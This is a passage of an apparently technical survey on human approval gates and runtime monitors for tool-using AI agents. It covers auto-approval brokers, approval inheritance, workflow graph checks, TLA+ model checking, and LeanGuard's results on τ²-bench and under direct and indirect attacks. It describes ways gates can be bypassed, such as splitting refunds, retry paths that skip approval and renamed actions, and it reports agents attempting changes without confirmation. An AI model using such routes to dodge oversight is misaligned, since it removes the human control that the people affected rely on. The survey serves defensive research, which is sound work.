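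According to *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), 32 of 41 open-source programs and toolkits for connecting agents to MCP tools have no approval step in a default setup.

### Skills that stop triggering prompts

Metere argues that people who must approve every irreversible call soon approve everything. He proposes checking skills in advance and no longer asking for approval of the ones that pass. Each skill's manifest records one of four verification levels.

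A skill is "unverified" by default, even with a valid signature, because a signature identifies the signer and does not show what the skill does. Every irreversible call made under an unverified skill goes through the gate. A skill becomes "declared" when an authorized signer examines it and attests that its effects stay within the manifest. The broker then automatically approves irreversible calls within the manifest, and only calls outside it may reach a person.

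A "tested" skill has also passed trial runs with agents instructed to be destructive. In these runs, the log of approved actions had to match the actual changes. The runtime makes the same comparison during normal use and ends the session if the two don't match. A "formal" skill requires a machine-checkable proof that it stays within its manifest. Metere calls this level aspirational, and the runtime treats such a skill like a tested one.

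The operator sets the level before the session starts, and the agent cannot raise it. If the agent tries to edit a loaded skill, the edit counts as an irreversible action and goes to the gate for approval.

Prompts for declared actions therefore stop at the second level, because a signer has examined the skill. Testing the skill or formally verifying it adds confidence but doesn't remove any more prompts. The check also covers kinds of action rather than individual decisions. If a refund skill's manifest includes payments, a customer who persuades the agent to give an unjustified refund gets the money without anyone seeing the request.

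### What automatic approval does to the theorem

The shop's original theorem said that a member of staff had approved every refund. With automatic approvals, the gate guarantees only this:

`∀x: G(act(x) → O (person(x) ∨ auto(x)))`

Here `person(x)` is an approval by a member of staff and `auto(x)` is an approval by a rule. A run in which no person took part can satisfy this formula. If `R(x)` means that the automatic rule covers `x`, the gate can still guarantee human approval for the rest:

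`∀x: G((act(x) ∧ ¬R(x)) → O person(x))`

If `R` covers refunds of up to 20, the theorem guarantees that a person approved every larger refund. Adding actions to `R` reduces how many are guaranteed human approval, and none are if `R` covers everything. The rule for small refunds applies to each call separately, so it would approve a refund of 600 split into thirty refunds of 20.

The change is easy to miss if the log records both kinds of approval as `approve`, because the original formula still holds. Metere's log avoids this by recording which broker made each decision. His guidelines also forbid any switch that turns the gate off. However, a broker that approves everything removes the person even though the gate is still running. Metere used such a broker in 27,000 simulated runs, so the results don't measure human decisions.

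L3M's theorem also guarantees less human involvement than its wording suggests. Eisenach and colleagues prove that, under the default settings, calls to a tool whose effects cannot be undone and have no preset limit are always reviewed. The reviewer is a language model, and if it judges the call safe and the agent keeps its proposal, the call runs. The system consults a person only if the agent and the reviewer still disagree after a short exchange. In unattended sessions, it uses a preset answer instead, which is a rejection by default.

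The case for automatic approval is that people review badly when they see too many prompts. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, but according to an account of the same study by the website Hyrax, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands. Their block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89%. These are Anthropic's figures for its own product. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study of a permission system, 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts.

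A rule that exempts some actions from approval can also exempt harmful ones, which nobody then reviews. Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often this would happen by applying several policies to 2,158 recorded agent runs, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. Requiring approval for writes but not reads would have produced 1,895 prompts in the 1,209 harmless runs and stopped 18 of the 29 harmful actions for approval. Prompting only for high-severity calls would have reduced the prompts to 1,087 but stopped only nine of the harmful actions.

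A third policy also required approval for web requests made after the agent had read data, because those requests can leak the data. It would have stopped all 29 actions with only nine more prompts than the simple split. This result depends entirely on how the policy treats web requests, and it is impossible to tell from recordings what the agents would have done after a refusal. Still, the result suggests that which calls need approval matters more than how many prompts there are. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in simulations with an assumed model of fatigue.

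Narrow rules limit the damage from a wrong approval. An ordinary "Always Allow" for `refund` would cover every later refund, whatever the amount. The system in *Options, Not Clicks* restricts each of these permissions to a boundary, such as a directory or a group of email addresses. The shop could similarly allow refunds for one order up to a fixed amount.

### Approval across a chain of agents

An agent can also pass work to another agent, which may have different approval rules. Suppose the shop's agent sends refunds to a payments agent run by the finance department. The finance department requires no approval because it assumes the shop has already obtained it. If only the payments agent's rules apply, the refund goes out without approval.

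Tripathi and colleagues prevent this by combining the requirements. For an agent `v` and an action `a`, `H_v(a)` is true if `v`'s rules require approval for `a`. When agent `i` calls agent `j`, the requirement for the call is:

`H_i→j(a) = H_i(a) ∨ H_j(a)`

For a longer path of agents `v0, v1, …, vk`, the algorithm keeps a flag `h`. It starts with `h = H_v0(a)` and replaces `h` with `h ∨ H_v(a)` at each later agent `v`. Before it permits the action, it checks whether `h` is true and whether an approval exists.

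Their lemma is that if any agent on the path requires approval for `a`, the algorithm returns "requires approval" unless evidence of an approval is present. In the proof, `h` at the end of the path is the disjunction of all the agents' requirements, so one true requirement makes it true and no later agent can make it false. The algorithm checks `h` before it permits anything, so the action cannot proceed without an approval. Strictly, the algorithm may return a denial first if the path is too long or a required tool is missing, but the action doesn't run in that case either.

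Like the rest of this section, the lemma depends on how actions are classified, because each agent's rule has to match the action that finally runs. If the shop's rule mentions `refund` but the payments agent calls `bank_transfer`, the shop's requirement is false for that call and adds nothing to the disjunction. The runtime must also know the whole path. Tripathi and colleagues report that approval inheritance works on the core paths of their implementation, but queues for approvals that arrive later are still under development.

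The algorithm also records whether an action was approved but not who approved it. If the shop requires its manager's approval and the finance department requires its own, either approval satisfies both requirements. An automatic approval, such as one issued by Metere's broker, could therefore satisfy the requirement of an agent whose owner expected a person to decide. An automatic rule that only makes its own agent's `H_v(a)` false avoids this problem, because other agents' requirements still apply.

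## Checking the workflow before it runs

Once the shop has decided which calls need approval, it can check, before any customer writes in, whether any path through the workflow reaches one of those calls without passing the gate. This is easiest when the developer has fixed the order of the steps and the language model only fills in their content. The workflow is then a graph in which each step is a node, with an arrow to every step that can follow it.

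Suppose the shop's refund workflow looks like this:

```
start → read → look_up → draft → approve → pay → done
                  │                         ↑
                  └───────── retry ─────────┘
```

Normally the agent reads the message, looks up the order and drafts a refund, which a staff member approves before the payment. A developer later added `retry` for runs that crashed halfway. If the look-up finds an unfinished refund for the order, the workflow sends it straight to `pay`, on the assumption that somebody approved it before the crash. If the crash came before the approval, the workflow pays a refund that nobody approved.

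Tests could easily miss this fault, because the crash has to come at the right moment. Deleting `approve` and its arrows from the graph exposes it immediately, because a path still leads from `start` to `pay` through `read`, `look_up` and `retry`. The developer can repair the workflow by making `retry` lead to `approve` instead of `pay`. The same deletion then leaves no path from `start` to `pay`.

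The deleted part must represent an approval that somebody gave. A real `approve` step has a second arrow for rejected refunds, which might lead to a reply to the customer. If a developer connected that arrow to `pay` by mistake, deleting the whole node would hide the error, because every path to `pay` would still go through `approve`. Deleting only the arrow for approved refunds is safer.

### Dominance and reachability

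A node `d` dominates a node `n` if every path from the start to `n` passes through `d`. The deletion test checks this because deleting `d` removes exactly the paths that pass through it. In the repaired workflow, `approve` dominates `pay`. Every run follows a path in the graph, so no run can reach `pay` before `approve`, and the precedence formula `(¬act) W approve` holds.

The test needs only a simple search:

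1. Delete `approve`. Mark `start` and put it on a list.
2. Take a node off the list. Follow each of its arrows, and if the node at the other end has no mark, mark it and add it to the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until the list is empty. If `pay` has a mark, a path around the approval exists.

In the faulty workflow, the search marks `read`, `look_up`, `draft` and `retry`, and reaches `pay` from `retry`. If it also records the previous node each time it marks a new one, it can print the offending path.

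The search adds each node to the list at most once and follows each arrow at most once, so its running time is linear in the number of nodes plus the number of arrows. Listing all paths would take far longer, because a workflow with twenty two-way choices in a row can have just 61 nodes and 80 arrows but more than a million paths.

The search ignores the conditions on the arrows and treats every fork as if the unrestricted proposer chose the branch, so it can't miss a route that the graph contains. It can raise a false alarm, for example if the code behind `retry` already blocks refunds without a stored approval. But it can't find routes that are missing from the graph, so its result holds for the real workflow only under complete mediation.

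An agent that chooses its tools freely has a much simpler graph, with an arrow from the model's step to every tool. An approval tool that the model can skip dominates none of the other tools, because the model can call them directly. The gate therefore has to be on the arrow into `pay`, where the orchestrator forwards the model's call.

Graph checks can also serve purposes other than safety. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026) uses Lean to check that every step of a workflow is reachable and that no step reads a variable before it is set. A further layer proves that the steps fit together, assuming that each model step can deliver its stated result whenever its preconditions hold. This assumption is reasonable for finding design errors, and on two benchmarks the workflows that passed outperformed those that failed by 11.94% on average. A proof about an approval gate can't rely on it,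 because the proof has to cover the unrestricted proposer.

### Gates on different branches

Suppose a member of staff may approve refunds of up to 500, and only the manager may approve larger ones. The `draft` node leads to `staff` or `manager`, and both lead to `pay`. Neither gate dominates the payment, since deleting either one leaves a path through the other. Deleting both makes the payment unreachable. A set of nodes whose deletion does this is called a cut, and one search with the whole set deleted is enough to check for it.

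A cut is still too weak for the shop's rule, because if an arrow wrongly leads large refunds to `staff`, every path still passes through one of the two gates. The shop has to check that each branch passes through the gate it requires. For large refunds, it keeps only the arrows that a refund over 500 can take, deletes `manager`, and searches for a path to `pay`. For small refunds, it does the same with `staff`, or with both gates if the manager may approve small refunds too.

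If a refund required signatures from two approvers, both approval gates would have to dominate the payment, and checking this would take a separate deletion test for each gate.

Bindschaedler and colleagues use dominance where a single gate is enough and what they call a barrier cut where branches need different gates. Their plans are graphs in which each step retrieves information, verifies something, asks a human or acts on the outside world. Each human gate has a type that specifies the action the gate protects, the authority the reviewer needs, the decisions the reviewer can make and the evidence the reviewer sees. Every path to the action has an obligation that identifies the path, the type of gate it needs and the specific gates that can satisfy it. A large refund approved by `staff` would pass a plain cut test but fail its obligation. The design does not cover approvals by several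 people.

Before the run, a validator checks the plan and issues a certificate that names the gates required for the action. The run could still depart from the plan, so the runtime also records the path taken. This record comes from the runtime or from signed step events, never from the language model. The adapter that performs the action checks that the recorded path exists in the plan, matches exactly one obligation and contains a resolved gate that meets it. The adapter also checks three other conditions, which mostly concern changes after the approval.

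The plans cannot contain loops, because a loop creates an unlimited number of paths and each path would need an obligation. A developer therefore has to unroll a retry loop into a fixed number of copies. The plain deletion test allows loops because it marks each node only once, however often a run could return to it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their validator on 999 synthetic plans with 333 different branching structures. They inserted three faults: a missing gate, a gate of the wrong type, and a gate that covers only some of the paths, as in the shop's faulty workflow. The validator accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. They call this a unit test of the algorithm, which is fair because they wrote both the plans and the faults. The test doesn't measure how often real workflows have such faults or how hard it is to get around the gate in practice. They also note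 that no check of the plan can find a path that exists at run time but is missing from the plan.

### Workflows with memory

Dominance covers the order of steps, but not how often they run. Suppose the payment service sometimes fails to respond, and the developer adds an arrow from `pay` back to `pay` to retry. The approval still dominates the payment, but if the first payment went through and only the response was lost, the workflow pays the customer twice on one approval.

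The graph can't show this, because `pay` is the same node on both visits. Adding the program's memory to the nodes fixes the problem. Each node then represents a state, made up of the current step and everything the program has stored, such as whether an approval is still unused. The first visit becomes "at `pay`, approval unused" and the second "at `pay`, approval used", and the shop can check whether money ever leaves from the second state. A model checker builds this larger graph from a description of the system and searches it much as before.

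States can also describe several runs at once. Suppose two runs of the agent handle the same order, and each checks that the approval is unused, pays, and then marks the approval as used. If both check before either marks it, both pay. A model checker finds this double payment if the description treats checking and marking as separate steps.

Checking the workflow is difficult because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of orders. Suppose the gate records one of four stages for each order: no request, pending, approved or paid. The orders progress independently, so every combination can occur, and `n` orders have `4ⁿ` states. If the gate must also record withdrawn approvals, there are five stages and `5ⁿ` states.

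| Orders | States with four stages | States with five stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 16 | 25 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 9,765,625 |
| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | about 95 trillion |

This growth is usually called state explosion. A checker that stores the states it has visited needs to explore each one only once, so it doesn't have to follow every possible sequence of events. This saves a lot of work, because ten orders that each go through three steps can interleave in about 4 × 10²⁴ ways, and most of these sequences pass through the same states. The saving disappears when the state includes the full history, because the same events in a different sequence then produce a different state.

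### Bounded and unbounded results

Counters and logs can grow without limit, so many systems have infinitely many states. The modeller sets bounds to make the search finite, and the choice of bounds determines what the result covers. If the model of the shop has two orders and the checker visits every reachable state, the result covers runs of any length with two orders. A check that stops after eight events covers only the first eight events of any run.

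For example, suppose the gate recognizes used approvals by their numbers but stores only the last hundred. After a hundred further refunds, the first approval's number is no longer stored, and the agent can use that approval again. A search of eight events misses this flaw, as does a search of every state of a model in which the reviewer can issue only ten approvals.

A proof that covers runs of every length normally uses induction, which means showing that a property holds at the start and that every possible step preserves it. For this gate, the property would be that the store contains every used approval, and the proof would fail at the step that discards an old number. Bounded searches are still valuable because many faults need only a short run, such as the double payment above, which takes one approval and two payments.

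Checks of recorded runs cover only those runs. *AgentVerify* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, has "model checking" in its title, but its evaluation analyzes recorded runs from 15 synthetic scenarios.

### Two TLA+ models of agent authorization

TLA+ is a language for describing a system as states and steps, and TLC is a model checker for it. Two preprints from 2026 use them to check rules about what agents may do, though neither deals with human approval.

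*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) considers agents that call other agents. The called agent publishes a usage policy, and the calling agent must record a view on every clause before it uses any of the other agent's skills. Before each call, it also records an "adherence event" with the clause it checked and whether the call may go ahead. The model has seven states, including accepted, rejected, conditionally accepted and stale.

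TLC checked seven safety properties and two liveness properties. One of the safety properties, `NoSkillWithoutConsent`, is a precedence property, which requires an accepting consent record before any skill call. Another resembles the rule for withdrawn approvals. If the calling agent's model, tools or settings have changed since it consented, it may not make a call until it consents again. The liveness properties require every such change and every new policy version to lead eventually to a new consent record. They assume that any step that remains possible eventually happens.

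All nine properties held when checked with up to three policy versions, four adherence events per consent and two versions of the agent's capabilities. Kadaboina chose these limits to reflect realistic use and notes that proving the properties beyond them would require induction. The check would have missed a fault that needs a fourth policy version.

`NoSkillWithoutConsent` also has the weakness of the simple precedence formula. It requires only an accepting record somewhere in the chain, so it holds even if the agent accepted version 1 of the policy, rejected version 2 and then made a call. The state machine may well prevent this, but none of the other safety properties, as worded, appears to forbid it. The consent also comes from the agent itself. In the demonstration, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash read the clauses and recorded whether it understood and disputed them. The model checking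 therefore covers whether a consent record exists before a call, but not whether a person has agreed to anything.

*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) models a gate that gives each request a risk score. In the basic model, the score is the sum of a value for the kind of operation and a value for the resource. The gate approves requests that score up to 39, denies those that score 70 or more, and escalates the rest, which must wait for a further decision. A financial operation (35) on a sensitive resource (15) scores 50, so the gate escalates it.

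The paper's central invariant, `RiskDeterminism`, requires two requests for the same operation and resource to receive the same score. The basic model computes the score as a function of only these two inputs, so the invariant holds by construction, as Fernandez acknowledges. TLC could not have found a violation, however badly the scores or thresholds were chosen. The invariant `Safety`, which requires every approved request to have scored at most 39, adds little because the model defines approval by that threshold.

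The basic model also shows how quickly the number of states grows when each state contains a history. Its only variable is a ledger, an ordered log of up to five requests. Two agents, four kinds of operation and three resources allow 24 different requests, which gives 8,308,825 possible ledgers. Raising the limit to six requests would give about 199 million.

An extended model adds a rule against agents that send too many requests and a cooldown after repeated denials, during which the gate denies everything the agent requests. These additions create more ways for the design to go wrong. For example, one invariant requires that a cooldown never begins before the agent has reached the set number of denials. A design mistake in how successive steps update a counter could violate it. With one agent, TLC visited all 3,147,864 reachable states and found no violation of the eleven invariants or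 the four temporal properties.

With two agents and a ledger limited to six entries, TLC reported that a liveness property failed. Fernandez attributes this to the limit. The two agents together can fill the ledger before either has sent the four requests that trigger a denial. The model then stops, so the required denial never occurs. The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because TLC ran out of memory before it could output the failing run. Such a limit can also hide faults. If the ledger had room for only three requests, the rule against excessive requests would never apply, and every safety property about it would hold vacuously.

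Fernandez then raised the limit to eleven entries. TLC examined 4,294,930,695 distinct states in ten and a half hours without finding a safety violation, and stopped when the disk was full. Because the search did not finish, unexplored states within the chosen bounds could still contain a violation. The abstract presents two-agent safety as verified across the states examined. The appendix describes the work more carefully, as model checking of selected properties in a bounded model, and avoids the phrase "formally verified".

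None of the eleven invariants concerns human approval. In the basic model, the gate writes an escalated request into the ledger, and no later step lets a person decide on it. The model also evaluates and records each request in a single step, so it cannot represent faults in which two runs use the same approval at the same time.

### Searching with the monitor's own functions

A TLA+ model is a second description of the gate, separate from the program that runs. Shivakumar and colleagues avoid this duplication in Agenra, whose analyzer explores possible workflows by calling the same Lean functions that check the agent's calls at run time. The analyzer takes tool results from a list the developer supplies instead of running the tools.

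The search starts from the initial state and tries every call in the model with every suitable combination of earlier results as arguments. It also tries every listed outcome and every action the modelled reviewer can take. Each admitted call and each reviewer action counts as one event. A denied call changes nothing. If a tool fails after the monitor admits the call, the attempt still counts against the agent's quota and that branch of the search ends.

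Shivakumar and colleagues proved in Lean that a completed search with a limit of `k` events satisfies

`s ∈ R ⟺ Reach≤k(s₀, s)`

Here `R` is the set of states the search returns, and the right-hand side means that the supplied model can reach `s` from the initial state `s₀` in at most `k` events. Every violation the search reports can therefore occur in the model, and the search finds every state the model can reach within `k` events.

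The developer defines which states are bad and which are useful. For the shop, a bad state would be one in which a refund has gone out without a matching approval, and a useful state one in which an approved refund has gone out. If the search finds a bad state, it returns the run that leads there, which the researchers then replay on the actual tools. Otherwise it gives one of these verdicts:

| Search | Verdict |
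|---|---|
| Complete, with no bad state and at least one useful state | `BOUNDED_SAFE` |
| Complete, with no bad state and no useful state | `VACUOUS` |
| Out of time or budget, or stopped by an error | `INCONCLUSIVE` |
| Input that the analyzer does not support | `UNSUPPORTED` |

The verdict is `VACUOUS` for the gate that refuses every refund, and also when the event limit is too low for the task. In the main example, an agent may send the public part of a private report to a colleague once, after a reviewer has approved the message. A delivery takes six events (five calls and one approval), so the verdict was `VACUOUS` with limits of four and five events and `BOUNDED_SAFE` with a limit of six.

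The modelled reviewer approves every message the agent proposes, so the verification result doesn't depend on careful reviewing. Only the other rules can stop a message with the wrong content or recipient. When Shivakumar and colleagues raised the quota from one message to two, the search found a run in which the agent sent the report twice, each time with a new approval. Removing either the approval requirement or the rule about where the message text must come from also produced violations that the researchers could replay.

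Search time grows quickly with the number of events. With six events, the search visited 66,575 nodes in 0.8 seconds, and with eight it visited 12,334,711 in about two and a half minutes. At this rate of growth, ten events would take around eight hours. The actual time would probably be longer, because later calls have more earlier results to choose from. The search keeps the full history and does not merge equal states, so it follows every order of events separately. A version that does not store the whole tree needs only about 35 megabytes of memory, but it still visits every node.

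Smaller tasks are easier to check. A model of supplier payments, the example closest to the shop's refunds, had 54 nodes with a limit of four events. Of 24 configurations searched with a budget of 2,000 nodes, nine were `BOUNDED_SAFE`, eight were `VACUOUS` and seven exhausted the budget. So 15 of the 24 searches gave no evidence that the workflow was both safe and usable.

`BOUNDED_SAFE` also depends on the list of tool results. If the real payment service can return an answer that the developer did not list, the theorem doesn't cover what happens next. In the report example, the researchers took the results from the outputs of a local application, including its errors, which is harder to do for a service run by someone else. The verdict also doesn't cover events after the length limit. Agenra's separate theorem about approvals uses induction and has no such limit.

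Induction also helps when a shop changes its rules. Suppose the monitor searches a list of permissions in order, and each permission allows one refund. The first is for order 5203 and the second is for order 4417. The shop then widens the first permission to cover either order. A refund for order 4417 now uses up the first permission, so a later refund for order 5203 fails, even though the shop only loosened its rules. Order 4417 can also receive a second refund.

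Shivakumar and colleagues detect such losses by comparing the old and new permissions step by step. If every refund that succeeds under the old list also succeeds under the new one, and the remaining quotas stay suitably related afterwards, by induction every old workflow still succeeds, whatever its length. They tested this check on 51 changes they had written themselves. It certified all 21 changes that preserved the required workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. A certified change can still be unsafe. For example, raising the message quota to two preserves every earlier workflow and passes the check, but also permits the second message.

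## Checking each tool call while the agent runs

An agent that plans as it goes has no fixed order of steps to check in advance. A monitor therefore has to decide on each call when the model proposes it. Its decision can depend on what has happened so far but not on what the agent will do next, which limits the rules it can enforce.

### Rules that blocking can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs. The slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* summarize his conditions on the monitor: it sees every event that matters to the policy, judges only the current run, and bases a refusal only on the run up to that point. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

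More precisely, a property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a prefix that cannot be extended to a trace that satisfies the property. For the shop's rule, this prefix ends with the unapproved payment. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) also uses this definition.

Blocking can enforce only safety properties. Suppose a monitor enforces a rule correctly and stops a violating run after the events `u`. Its decision depends only on `u`, so it stops every run that begins with `u`. A correct monitor never stops a run that would satisfy the rule, so no continuation of `u` satisfies it. The same holds for every violating run, so the rule is a safety property.

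"After opening a file, always close it" is not a safety property, because no finite sequence of calls permanently violates it. Even after reading from an open file a thousand times, the agent could close it with its next call. A monitor that refused the next read would also stop an agent that was about to read once more and then close the file, and the refusal would not close the file.

The monitor can also enforce a related rule, that the agent may not end its run while a file is open, because it can block the one event that would break the rule. Anand and colleagues' system similarly blocks the end of the run until a booking has succeeded. But the agent may still never close the file, because no monitor can block a crash and the agent can keep making harmless calls forever.

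Other monitors can do more than stop a program. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) describes a hierarchy that Ligatti and colleagues studied. Truncation automata end the run, suppression automata drop single actions, insertion automata add actions, and edit automata can both drop and add them. An approval gate usually drops the refused call and lets the agent continue. A monitor that can add actions could close the file itself. Adding actions wouldn't help with a missing approval, because an approval the monitor inserted would not be a person's decision.

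A monitor can enforce a safety property only if it can block the event that would violate the property. "Every approved refund goes out within an hour" is a safety property, since a violation is visible after an hour, but the monitor can't stop time from passing. The shop's rule is enforceable because only a refund call can violate it, and the monitor can block that call. The rule is a history-based access-control policy, a kind of policy that Basin (2012) gives as an example of what Schneider's monitors can enforce.

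Some requirements can only be checked by comparing several runs. For example, to show that the tone of a customer's message doesn't affect the refund, the shop would have to compare runs with different messages. According to *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, monitors can't generally enforce such policies.

### One refund through LeanGuard

LeanGuard, a monitor by Sankar and colleagues, is a working example of such a check. In its retail policy, the customer rather than a member of staff confirms a change, but the mechanism would be the same for the shop.

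Suppose a customer wants to return order 4417 and get a refund of 60 to the card used to pay for it. The model writes an ordinary tool call and needs no information about the monitor. The program that hosts the agent intercepts the call before it reaches the tool. An adapter then takes a snapshot of the shop's database, checks the form of the arguments, and derives the facts the rules require, such as who owns the order, whether it has arrived, and how the customer paid. The monitor adds its journal of earlier events in the run.

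The monitor now evaluates the rules. The retail policy requires, among other things, that the agent has authenticated the customer and read the status of the order, that the order belongs to this customer and has been delivered, that the refund goes to a permitted payment method, and that the customer has confirmed this return. All of these hold except the last, so the monitor denies the call. It can return the name of the failed rule with a hint, such as an instruction to ask the customer. The customer then confirms on a screen that the agent doesn't control, and the agent proposes the same call again. A simplified journal of the run might look like this:

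```
1  customer authenticated
2  order 4417 read: delivered, paid by card
3  return of 4417 to card: denied, no confirmation
4  customer confirmed the return
5  return of 4417 to card: allowed
6  dispatch reserved
7  outcome: success
```

The monitor makes the reservation in line 6 before the tool runs. If the payment service pays the refund but its response is lost, the monitor records the outcome as unknown and keeps the reservation. The confirmation counts as used as soon as the call is dispatched, so the agent can't repeat the refund while nobody knows whether the first one went through.

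### The admission formula

A LeanGuard policy consists of permits, requirements and forbids. If `c` is the context of a call, meaning the call itself, the facts from the adapter and the journal, the monitor decides by this formula:

`allow(c) ⟺ (some permit holds of c) ∧ (every requirement holds of c) ∧ (no forbid holds of c) ∧ (no evaluation error)`

Each part refers only to the rules that apply to the call. A broad permit can't override a requirement, because both have to hold. A forbid is logically the same as a requirement with "not" in front of it, and the τ²-bench policies express all their prohibitions as requirements.

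The monitor denies any call that no permit applies to, because "some permit holds" is then false. A permitted call runs without further checks if no requirement applies to it, because "every requirement holds" is then true. Each τ²-bench policy has a single permit that covers all the tools in its domain. If the shop added a tool to such a permit without a confirmation requirement, the tool would run unconfirmed, like the unclassified `store_credit`.

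The condition on errors makes the monitor fail-closed, meaning it denies the action when evidence is missing or a check produces an error. Suppose a refund must not go to a new account, and the account's record is missing. A program that treats the failed look-up as "false" would conclude that the account isn't new and allow the refund. A rule with "or" can also go wrong if one half fails and the program relies on the other. LeanGuard distinguishes an error from "false" and denies the call if any relevant part of the policy produces an error.

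This caution also stops legitimate work. LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls on τ²-bench, 72 of them because the adapter mishandled the precision of prices. LeanGuard also denies calls to tools whose effects it cannot model, such as general shell commands.

### The soundness theorem

Sankar and colleagues' main theorem is that, for every policy and context, if LeanGuard returns "allow", the context satisfies the admission formula as interpreted in LeanLTL, a Lean library for temporal logic.

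The proof shows that the evaluator and the LeanLTL semantics agree on every formula and every history. The evaluator is a program that goes through the journal and returns true or false. The LeanLTL semantics defines which histories satisfy a formula, without regard to how a program would check them. The proof would be trivial if the meaning of a formula were defined as whatever the monitor computes, but the two definitions are separate.

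For example, an evaluator for the withdrawal rule `SINCE (not revoke) approve` might have an off-by-one error and skip the event immediately after the approval. It would pass most tests but allow a refund after `approve`, `revoke`. The rule is false for that history under the semantics, so the evaluator would give a different result and the proof would fail. Time windows are another likely source of mistakes, because a ten-minute limit inside a larger formula has to count from the right event.

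Sankar and colleagues prove the agreement first for single temporal formulas, then for the combination of permits, requirements and forbids, and then for the full decision with its error condition. The agreement holds in both directions, so the monitor also never denies a call that satisfies the whole formula. Lean checks these proofs when someone builds the policy. During a run, the monitor executes the evaluator without constructing any proofs.

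But the two definitions share their basic predicates. `retail.order_owner`, for instance, is an ordinary Lean function that checks whether an order belongs to the authenticated customer. If it compared the wrong fields, the evaluator and the semantics would both use the wrong answer and still agree. The theorem also can't detect missing or misunderstood rules. A language model drafted the τ²-bench rules from the written policies, and people reviewed and corrected them before the experiment.

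We can conclude that the agent can't make a forbidden change in the real shop only if the adapter reports the database accurately and every consequential call passes through the monitor.

### Results on τ²-bench

The experiment used 278 tasks: 114 in retail, 50 in airline and 114 in telecom. Five Qwen models each attempted every task once in each of three arms. In the first, the agent had no guard. In the second, when LeanGuard denied a call, it returned only a notice that the call had not run. In the third, the notice also listed the failed rules and included a hint.

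| | No guard | LeanGuard, bare denial | LeanGuard with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls executed | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Calls stopped | – | 983 | 719 |
| Task success, all domains | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Retail | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Telecom | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |

Sankar and colleagues found the 33 forbidden calls by replaying the unguarded runs through the rules. Seventeen calls broke a rule about the order of events, 14 broke a rule about the current state, and three broke a prohibition; one call broke two of these kinds of rule. None of the 33 counts as a missing approval, because a replay can't show whether the customer consented. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often an unguarded agent acts without approval.

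The closest figure comes from LeanGuard's two arms, which stopped 338 attempts to make a change without the customer's confirmation. Of these, 180 were in airline, 143 in retail and 15 in telecom. The count includes retries, but it was high enough to show that the models often tried to act without a confirmation on record.

The guard's effect on task success depends on the domain. The overall drop with feedback, from 72.7% to 70.9%, is not statistically significant (p = 0.21), but the drop with a bare denial is (p = 0.007). In retail, the domain closest to the shop, success fell by about eight percentage points with either version. One of the models, with four billion parameters, also ran the benchmark's official test tasks four times each, and its success in retail fell from 86.9% to 75.0% with feedback, which suggests that the drop in retail is real. Some of it may come from the stricter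 rule that an agent can modify an order only once.

Agents later met the missing requirement and completed the action in 5.5% of cases after a bare denial, and in 9.1% when the denial included feedback. These low rates aren't necessarily a failure, because agents should never have attempted many of the denied actions.

For some denials, Lean can search for a correction by trying other values for the arguments. It returns a changed call only with a proof that the policy allows it. Sankar and colleagues tested this on the recorded denials after the runs had ended, so the agents never received the corrections. The search found a correction for 88 of the 252 denials caused by wrong arguments, in a median time of two milliseconds. In 64 of the 88, the correction was to send the refund to the original payment method. A corrected call would still have to pass the monitor, and an approval of the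 original call would not cover it.

The confirmations were simulated. One language model played the customer, and a separate model call decided what the customer would have confirmed on the trusted screen. The simulation produced errors, such as an approval that ignored the customer's payment limit. A language model that judged the finished runs flagged 182 calls that LeanGuard had allowed. In 71 of them, it disputed that the customer had consented, although LeanGuard had a matching confirmation on record. The judge also made mistakes, so the number of false confirmations is unknown. The theorem covers only whether the record contains an unused confirmation, so it holds even if that confirmation is false.

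Two other guards did not achieve the same result. The agent executed at least one forbidden call in 2.0% of runs without a guard, 1.6% with ToolSafe, which uses a model to screen calls, and 2.6% with Progent, which limits the agent's permissions. Neither guard's rate differs significantly from the unguarded rate. The comparison favours LeanGuard because its own rules defined which calls were forbidden.

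### Results under attack

In the DTap experiment, Sankar and colleagues let the agents read records but not change them. Across seven domains, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, and that of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. The success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

This read-only setting explains most of the loss. In 1,918 cases, an agent completed an ordinary task without the guard and failed with it. In 810 of these, LeanGuard first intervened because a change had no permission or approval. In another 992, all in the medical domain, it refused to let the agent register the patient, so none of the later steps could work. Only 103 cases began with a fail-closed check, which blocks a call when, for example, LeanGuard can't determine its effect. In the other 13, LeanGuard never intervened.

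Without the medical domain, the success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 60.2% to 24.3%, and the success rate of direct attacks fell from 59.9% to 2.5%. All of these rates exclude runs that the benchmark couldn't score, which were about 10% of the unguarded runs and 14% of the guarded ones.

In the 289 attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard allowed no tool call that changed anything. The harm was in the agent's text, such as a false statement about company policy or a manipulated diagnosis.

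### Solving for a future that complies

LeanGuard's rules look backwards, so it only has to evaluate them on recorded events. Agent-C, the system of Kamath and colleagues, also accepts rules about the future. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and gives the SMT solver Z3 this formula:

`(the events so far, including the proposed call) ∧ (the specification)`

Later events are unknown, so the solver can assign them any values. If it finds values that satisfy the formula, some continuation of the run complies with the rule and the call can go ahead. Otherwise, no continuation complies, and Agent-C refuses the call. This test matches the definition of a safety property, which is violated once a prefix of the run has no compliant continuation.

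The language includes the rule about files:

```
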